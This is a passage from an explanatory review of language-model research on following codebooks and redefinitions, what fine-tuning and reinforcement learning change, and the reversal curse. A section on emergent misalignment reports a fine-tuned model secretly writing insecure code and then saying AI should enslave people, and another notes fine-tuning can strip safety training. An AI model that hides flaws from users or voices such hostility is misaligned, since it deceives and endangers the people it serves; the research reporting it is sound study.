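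Some of these "errors" may come from the human labels or the codebook rather than the models. On average, the models scored slightly higher with one of the wrong definitions (82.6%) than with the right one (82.0%), so the human labels may not follow the official definition very closely. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, recommend that a person read a sample of disputed documents and decide whether the error lies in the model, the codebook or the reference label. They cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Part of the rule apparently existed only in the original team's discussions, so a model given the published text could not follow it.

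### Retrieved examples as votes

Retrieval improved ordinary accuracy much more than definitions did on two of the three codebooks. A model that receives the most similar labelled documents, as in the retrieval tests by Mishra and colleagues, could study these examples to work out what the categories mean, or it could just pick the most common label among them. To see how far the simpler strategy goes, the researchers removed the language model and let the retrieved examples vote:

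| Weighted F1, test documents | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, codebook only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral 7B, codebook and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Vote among the same examples, no language model | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

On Manifesto, the examples raised Mistral's score by 0.147. The vote alone scored 0.111 above the codebook-only score, which is 75% of that gain. On BFRS, the share was 93%. Across test and development documents, the share ranged from 74% to 93% for these two codebooks. The gain on CCC was too small for the ratio to mean much.

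The model did contribute something when the examples disagreed. In the quarter of Manifesto documents where the two leading labels were closest, Mistral got 47.6% right and the vote got 28.9%. When the examples were unanimous, the vote did better, with 93.8% right against Mistral's 83.1%. The study includes the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit," whose correct category was market regulation. Only one of the eight retrieved examples had that label, and Mistral chose economic growth, the label of the most similar example.

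The researchers also swapped two labels on the retrieved examples without changing the texts or their order. On CCC, they swapped "protest" and "rally". When the prompt contained only the examples, Llama 3.3 70B moved 69% of the documents it had previously placed in one of these categories to the other. When the prompt also included the original codebook, it moved 20%. The codebook reduced the share from 71% to 9% on Manifesto, but only from 89% to 79% on BFRS. The prompts with the codebook also listed the valid label names, so the definitions may not account for all of the reduction.

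If a rule changes, old examples can lead a model to keep following the old rule. When the researchers reassigned every definition but left the examples unchanged, Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new codebook. After they relabelled the examples to match, its score rose to 0.485 on Manifesto, 0.497 on CCC and 0.704 on BFRS.

Mishra and colleagues describe this as higher adherence to the new mapping, but it needn't involve the definitions. A vote among the relabelled examples would score the same as before (0.515, 0.649 and 0.760), because it doesn't depend on what the labels are called, and those scores are higher than Mistral's on all three codebooks. A shop that changes its refund rule should still correct its archive of past decisions, but improved results wouldn't prove that the assistant has understood the new clause.

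### Predicting without stating the rule

The codebook tests start from a written rule. In October 2026, *Beyond Prediction* tested the reverse, whether a model that learns from examples can state the rule behind them. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high. A hidden rule sorted the items into two classes, for example "HELP if attributes 1, 2 and 4 are each low or medium, otherwise HURT". The 48 rules required an item to meet all of several conditions, any of them, or at least a certain number. The prompt contained 100 or 200 sorted items, almost always enough to exclude every other possible rule.

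The four models (Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B) sorted 67 to 83% of new items correctly. But when the researchers asked the models for the rule and applied the answers, they sorted only 50 to 63% correctly, while guessing would get 50%. The models never listed exactly the right attributes. They named 6.6 to 7.5 on average, nearly all the attributes the items had, although no rule used more than four. They also tended to accept too many values for an attribute, and most models set the required number of conditions too high.

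Such rules perform badly because, when an item must meet every condition, each unnecessary attribute excludes more items, until the rule rejects almost everything. The test items were split evenly between two classes, so a rule that always gives the same answer is right half the time.

When the researchers supplied the correct rule, accuracy was usually above 75%, so the models weren't simply bad at applying rules. Reasoning step by step, or criticising and revising a first attempt, didn't reliably improve the rules the models stated.

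A model might predict by a rule it can't put into words, much as people speak grammatically without being able to explain the grammar. Or it might have no rule and compare each new item with similar ones in the prompt, which could plausibly get 70 or 80% right. Comparing the model's predictions with a vote among the nearest examples, like the one in the codebook study, would help distinguish these two possibilities. In either case, asking an assistant to explain its policy is a poor check on how it decides.

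Written hints strongly influenced the rules the models stated. When the prompt gave the relevant attributes and their permitted values, the models stated a correct rule at least 81% of the time for the "all" and "any" forms. When the researchers added one wrong value to each attribute in the hint, success on "any" rules fell to 38% or less. The sorted items still contradicted the wrong values, so the models seem to have repeated the hint instead of checking it against the examples. In the codebook study, by contrast, examples often overrode the written text. The two results may differ because a model asked to write down a rule can copy one from the prompt.

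Training changed the picture considerably. The researchers fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 rules of the "at least a certain number" form and tested it on new ones:

| Training | New items sorted correctly | Rule stated correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and sorting items | 98% | 97% |

Training on both tasks also worked for the "all" and "any" forms, which weren't in the training set. Training only on stating rules left the model no better than chance at sorting. Stating a rule and acting on it are evidently separate enough that training can improve one and ruin the other. But all the rules came from the same small artificial family, so it is hard to say whether similar training would help with a real refund policy.

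### Odd instructions and missing human comparisons

A codebook that puts marches under the label VIGIL looks like a mistake, and a sensible person might quietly correct it. A model's continued use of the original label could therefore reflect a reasonable inference about what the researcher meant. A fairer test would include a notice that the label had been changed.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested a written rule against the habits of Qwen2.5 14B. The prompts told the model to treat one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18 to 2%. An explicit redefinition could override a habit even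 in a fairly small model.

The redefinition was easy to undo. If an ordinary sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the question, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the redefinition, the sentence had almost no effect. This fits the Bayesian account, in which an instruction is one piece of evidence that later text can outweigh. The same effect may make the codebook audit harder than it looks, because a news report about a march will usually contain the word "march" in its normal sense.

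It is also unclear how well people would do, since *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* acknowledges that it has no human coders working under the same changes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used ordinary codebooks and texts from 14 published political science studies to compare 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three doctoral students. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and disagreements were concentrated in the same texts. This is encouraging for researchers who need labels, but it doesn't show that either group followed the definitions, since people and models share the same idea of what a march is. However, clarifying an incomplete codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that the wording had some effect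 on both.

### What frontier models do

The weak results above come mostly from small or older models, and newer ones do far better when a prompt redefines a single word. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three models in November 2026 on 1,244 questions, from a collection published in 2023, that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the normal meaning about 98% of the time, so they still had the habit that the one-sentence redefinition overrode.

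This counters the claim that language models in general can't follow a written definition over a familiar meaning. It doesn't show how frontier models would handle a whole codebook with up to 49 reassigned labels, because Mishra and colleagues audited only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The 2023 questions may also have been in the newer models' training data. Working out the consequences of a changed premise appears to be harder. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models on open-ended "what if" questions, but all six were far from perfect.

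Real documents contain redefinitions too. In one distribution contract in the study by Wu and Xiao, "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether this clause covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. Across the contracts, however, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the remaining errors. A model had drafted the keys, and when two models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key on only 13.

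The same experiments included an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Unlike a made-up word, a redefined common word looks familiar, so there is no sign that its definition is missing.

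Asking again doesn't reliably reveal wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of the full set of 761 questions wrongly, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Having the model write its own definition first corrected 86 answers but made 79 right answers wrong, while the real definition corrected 209 and made 6 wrong.

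In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, the search program included the relevant definition in only 29 to 44% of the sets of passages it fetched. If a shop's search program finds the refund clause but misses the handbook's definition of "delivery", even a model that follows nearly every definition it receives could give a confident wrong answer.

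## Models compared before and after training on a skill

If a shop's search program keeps missing the definition of "delivery", the owner may train the rule into the assistant instead. Researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after training and look at what changed inside it. They have mostly done this with counting, puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

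### A thin wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied what happens to an old ability when fine-tuning replaces it with a new one. They trained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often "a" occurs, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some fine-tuning datasets, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could still get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

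Models that had hardly practised counting "b" in pretraining took this shortcut, so they did well on strings with the pattern and badly on others. Models with more practice learned to count "b" properly, as long as some of the training strings broke the pattern.

Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that remains. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons from models that had taken the shortcut, the models could count "a" again and got worse at counting "b". A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the hidden states. They also retrained the models to count "a". Models with a lot of earlier training on "b" recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little needed about 3,000. A control model that had only ever learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability had clearly survived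 in the first group, but the second group had a smaller advantage over the control.

The refund rule allows the same kind of shortcut. If every order in the training data arrived ten days after purchase, the assistant could keep counting from the purchase date and add ten days. It would correctly give the lamp's deadline as 10 April, but it would give the same date for a lamp bought on 1 March and delivered on 3 March, whose deadline under the handbook is 2 April.

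The researchers repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. After one version of the initial fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of the stories, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining contained no twists. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated job.

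Fine-tuning did change which letters the model attended to when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut. Gentle fine-tuning therefore commonly produces a wrapper, but not every training run necessarily does.

Later studies examined supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in ordinary language models. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which it mainly changed models' choice of stylistic words and made them attend more to the instruction. They also found that the last layers change most, including in OLMo 2 32B, where similarity to the original hidden states stayed above 0.98 out of 1 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end.

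The layers that change most are evidently not always the best ones to train, even though these changes look like a wrapper near the output. A model with a LoRA add-on confined to its middle layers scored 37.5% on GSM8K's school maths problems, compared with 28% when the add-on covered all layers. Confining it to the first or last fifth of the layers made results worse.

### Rewarding right answers and counting attempts

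Most of the studies of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards below use a method called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, each gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of +1.73, so training makes them more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model would need something new to solve exactly these problems.

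To find out whether such training lets a model solve more problems or only solve the same ones more reliably, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a set of problems is the average. Here is an example with two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second.

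| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good if it gets one attempt, and it solves half as many problems if it gets 256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each. Somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the maths benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

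A lucky guess can also count as a success. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 23% of the problems right if it had 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and at least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On the AIME, it was 5 out of 6 for the base model and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

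They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could already have produced them. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but also makes it lose some others. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

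### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve but not what changed in its solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They let a base model write solutions and changed particular words as it wrote. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

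One possible explanation is that training only exaggerates the base model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sampling method that raises the probability of every response to the fourth power, which turns a 60 to 40 preference between two responses into roughly 84 to 16. The method brought no consistent gain on the AIME. On the easier problems of MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%.

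They then ran both models side by side on the same growing text. If the two models' most likely next tokens were the same, the program drew a token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it took the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and accuracy rose to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training:

(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 0.905

The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 109%, based on only 120 problems. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for this pair of models and two others, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

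All 1,920 combined solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the researchers also tested the base model with only that word as help.

| What the base model received | Right on one attempt | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.00% | 0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", and its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
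| The trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| "Wait", inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | Below the base model |

The opening word alone accounted for a third of the gain. The later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 percentage points on top of the opening, but they were hard to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, yet inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved accuracy. Inserting it after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

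The timing of "Wait" seems to matter. In one successful solution, the base model had just added 404 and 405, and the borrowed "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. But about three quarters of the replacements in the solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined only swapped one ordinary word for another.

Training changed more than the 4% figure suggests. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is around 250 choices in each one, and each choice affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The program also had to run the trained model at every step to find these choices. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own and about as long as the trained model's. Still, the result shows that the base model could carry out most of the work once something else made those choices.

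### Openings that set off reasoning

In the same month, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, reported an even larger effect from changing only the first words of the response. When they made Olmo 3 7B begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, which was also about as high as training raised it.

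They could find these openings without the right answers. They took 20 openings the model was already fairly likely to write, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose responses agreed with each other most often. Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

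The effect came from the model's training data, in which "Okay" began 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples. Wang, Dravid and colleagues took an earlier version of Olmo and repeated a late stage of its pretraining, on a smaller scale, after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, close to the 38.3% the same model reached with "Okay". Before the change, the model had answered a factorisation problem by making up a puzzle about chicken nuggets. In another version, they used "Okay," to introduce questions instead of answers. The model then followed "Okay" with a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

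Instructions may work in a similar way. After training in which "duck duck goose" replaced "step by step", the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy and "Think step by step" gave 15%. In this model, a phrase could work through its association with the right kind of text, even if its meaning had nothing to do with the task.

Even a fairly arbitrary trigger can start several thousand tokens of useful reasoning, much as a small function vector can start a whole task. A shop therefore can't judge how well its assistant understands a prompt from how much the prompt improves the answers.

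The two October studies differ on how much of the gain the opening explains. In Olmo, the trained and untrained models differed mainly in their first two tokens and made similar predictions after that. In Qwen3 4B, more of the gain came later. Harder problems can't fully explain this difference, because the "Okay" opening also helped Olmo on AIME problems. The researchers suggest that Olmo's training data may have made its openings unusually powerful. They found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and they studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, not the longer training that most products go through.

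### Better answers or better formatting

Some of what looks like better reasoning is better presentation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) followed Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct through 13 stages of GRPO training on maths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to from the words that activate it. The team used the same dictionary at every stage to see which features grew stronger.

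About ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The reward required the answer to be inside a special tag, so Du and colleagues scored every solution twice, with and without this requirement. They also added the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's hidden states.

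| | Right answer in the right tag | Right answer in any form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Accuracy more than tripled by the first measure and hardly changed by the second. In one example, the untrained model correctly calculated that the answer was 7 but left out the tag.

The next experiment used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. This is good evidence that training didn't make these particular problems solvable for the first time. But they were school problems that the original model solved in 23.5% of its attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems beyond the model's ability.

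When Du and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy without the tag requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved its reasoning somewhat. They also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had almost no effect. Activating the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. These features stayed active in the trained model as it worked through a problem but faded in the untrained model. Adding a fixed pattern could reproduce the formatting but not this sustained activity.

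### New skills from simpler ones

The strongest argument that reinforcement learning can create an ability concerns chains of unlikely steps, like those in the split-parcel order. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) considers a problem with five independent steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem with probability 0.0024, or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.168, or about once in six attempts. The model can now solve a problem that was practically beyond it, although training only improved its performance on steps it could already do some of the time.

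To test this, they invented four systems of calculation that pretraining could hardly have covered in this form. In one, the letters a to g stand for the base-7 digits 0 to 6, and each number is a move forwards or backwards. "FWD(ad) + BACK(ef)" means 3 steps forwards and 33 back, which makes 30 back. In base 7, 30 is written 42, so the answer is "BACK(ec)". They trained Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, only on single operations like this one, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

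Of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable. The researchers define this as at least one success in eight attempts. On these newly solvable chains, the models were right about 60% of the time. Accuracy on a whole chain followed the product of the accuracies on its steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

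A shop could benefit from the same effect. If it trained its assistant separately to find the last of several parcels and to move a Sunday deadline to Monday, the assistant might then handle an order that needs both, even if the training data contained no such order.

Cai and colleagues used a different method for problems that a model couldn't solve. They gave each of five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models 256 attempts at every training problem. Then they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. On average, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

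This extended what the models could solve, at least on that budget, but reinforcement learning didn't do so alone, since the stronger model's solutions added new information. The result fits Li and Liu's view of when reward training can create abilities.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied long reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The model's results improved by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Gains this large make it less plausible that such training only improves how a model presents its answers. But higher average scores don't show whether the original model could have found the same solutions with more attempts.

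### Features that emerge during training

If training builds something new, new features might appear in the hidden states. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) looked for them in Qwen2.5 maths models. It compared training on problems that the model usually solved (easy), sometimes solved (medium) and almost never solved (hard). Five features emerged only with easy problems, 4 only with medium ones and 35 only with hard ones.

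The paper's test doesn't quite show that the features from hard problems are "qualitatively new", as the paper describes them. A feature counted as emerging if its activity became more closely tied to words typical of reasoning during training, and if this increase was much larger than in the other two groups. Such a feature could have been weakly active from the start.

The model trained on the hard problems also had the worst results, scoring 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for the model trained on all the problems. The paper attributes this to rare successes that came from poor solutions. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. The answer happened to be right, so the reward strengthened the habit of answering without reasoning. Features that emerge in training may therefore reflect a new skill or a new bad habit.

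Rewriting the hard problems made them more useful for training. The researchers replaced a number in each question with an unknown, gave the model the original answer, and asked it to find the missing number. After the model trained on these versions, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.4% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 26.5% on Minerva. The model could learn from the relationships in these problems once it had a realistic chance of earning a reward.

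### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one skill can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none.

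In another version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant wrote it. Training on this version did not have the broad effect. Because the code was equally insecure in both versions, this difference suggests that the model learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

The broad effect of fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of code is hard to explain if fine-tuning only attaches a narrow habit to the words that trigger it. The model may already have learned to be malicious from pretraining text, which contains plenty of malicious characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traced much of the effect to features that respond to such characters. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how often the model gave harmful answers, and training on a few hundred good examples restored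 its normal behaviour. This suggests that the effect was broad because fine-tuning brought out a general character the model already had.

This is a reason for a shop that trains an assistant on refund decisions to test it on more than refunds. If staff misled customers about their rights in many of the old conversations used for training, the assistant might learn something more general than a refund policy.

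### When a reachable solution counts as learned

Researchers who favour elicitation often argue that if a base model can produce a solution within some number of attempts, training didn't teach it. This conclusion depends on the number of attempts chosen, as Li and Liu's distinction does. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.0024 per attempt has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,048. Wang, Li and colleagues would probably count such a problem as unsolvable before training. Yue and colleagues, who sampled up to 2,048 solutions for the hardest AIME problems, would almost certainly have found a solution.

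Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, but they reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical reach. This is a fair reply about what the base model contains, but it doesn't address how well the model works in practice, where a customer who asks about a refund gets one answer.

Someone also has to recognise which attempt is right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one right answer in 16 attempts for 36.7% of the problems, but its most frequent answer was right for only 16.7%. The trained model was right in 23.1% of single attempts, and its most frequent answer was right for 26.7% of the problems. The base model often produced the right answer but didn't give it most often, which is a large part of being able to solve a problem.

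Pass@k can also miss things that training added. In the side-by-side experiment, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, which alone would suggest that training had added nothing. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. This doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it does show that the trained model's choices were more useful than its own results at 256 attempts indicated.

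The argument from sampling is more useful for deciding whether training is necessary. If a model already succeeds fairly often, a cheaper method may do nearly as well. In Du and colleagues' tests, a few worked examples in the prompt raised an untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Before paying for training, a shop could test whether worked examples help enough, both on cases its assistant gets right one time in four and on cases it almost never gets right.

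All the reinforcement learning experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Their results don't establish limits for frontier systems, which have more pretraining and go through longer and more varied training. In 2026 such systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems can't have memorised them, although they may have built them from familiar steps. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much of this ability came from pretraining, how much from reinforcement learning and how much from long searches at run time. But anyone who claims that adaptation can only refine what a model already does on its own would now have to explain these proofs.

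## Facts trained into a model and facts placed in its prompt

A shop's AI assistant needs skills and also facts, such as which warehouse takes returned lamps. The shop can put such a fact in the prompt or train it into the weights. The assistant may repeat the fact correctly either way, but what else it can do with the fact depends a good deal on which method the shop used.

### The reversal curse

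Suppose the shop trains its assistant on the sentence "The Marlow depot is the warehouse that takes returned lamps." The assistant may then correctly answer "What is the Marlow depot?" but fail to answer "Which warehouse takes returned lamps?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models regularly fail in this way.

They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about them, with 30 wordings of each fact. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got these results:

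| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The researchers also found that, given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders didn't help.

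Word order mattered for instructions too. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions in the form "Answer this question with this answer", but fewer than 7% of those in the form "Answer with this when you see this question".

GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but could name the child of one of these parents only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. When a fact was in its prompt, however, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

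*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence should be reversed, because swapping the two halves of a statement can produce a claim the original doesn't support. For example, if all lamps go to Marlow, it doesn't follow that everything at Marlow is a lamp.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts, and separately put the same facts in the prompt of the untuned model. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. They then checked whether the model gave a correct conclusion a higher probability than incorrect ones.

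| Inference | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a celebrity's description to the name | Almost always right | Almost never right |
| From "femp are more dangerous than glon" to "glon are less dangerous than femp" | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Worse than the prompt |
| From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" to "all troff are yomp" | Much better than fine-tuning | Somewhat better than chance |
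| Reversing a fact that belongs to a large body of related facts | Better than fine-tuning | Somewhat better than chance |
| Conclusions about a category when training gives only its parent category | Hardly better than fine-tuning | Poor |

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on celebrities, although guessing among the four names would get 25% right. It lacked the link from description to name, and it consistently chose wrong names that it had been trained to produce, which pushed its score below chance.

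The large body of facts described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuning on these facts did allow some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could work them out from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may get "eagles are a type of bird" right because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

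They also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. The shop could do the same with its handbook, so that the assistant's training text also included "Returned lamps go to the Marlow depot."

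### Why the reverse is missing, and what the cures store

Wang and Sun (2025) propose in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a transformer represents the same thing differently depending on its role. Its early layers form one representation of the depot when the model reads "Marlow depot" in a question, and its late layers form another when the model is about to give "Marlow depot" as an answer. If nothing links the two representations, training one leaves the other unchanged.

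To test this, they gave small transformers a single ready-made vector for each person or thing, instead of a name made of tokens. They trained the models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. The models could reverse the one-way facts quite reliably, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 would mean it always came second. Transformers can evidently learn to reverse facts, at least when they don't also have to work out which names refer to the same thing.

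Wang and Sun also blame interference between similar names. Suppose two names, A and B, activate the patterns of neurons α and β, and the model learns about both in the same training step. Then, in a simplified layer,

change in A's representation = −(step size) × (|α|² × gradient for A + (α · β) × gradient for B)

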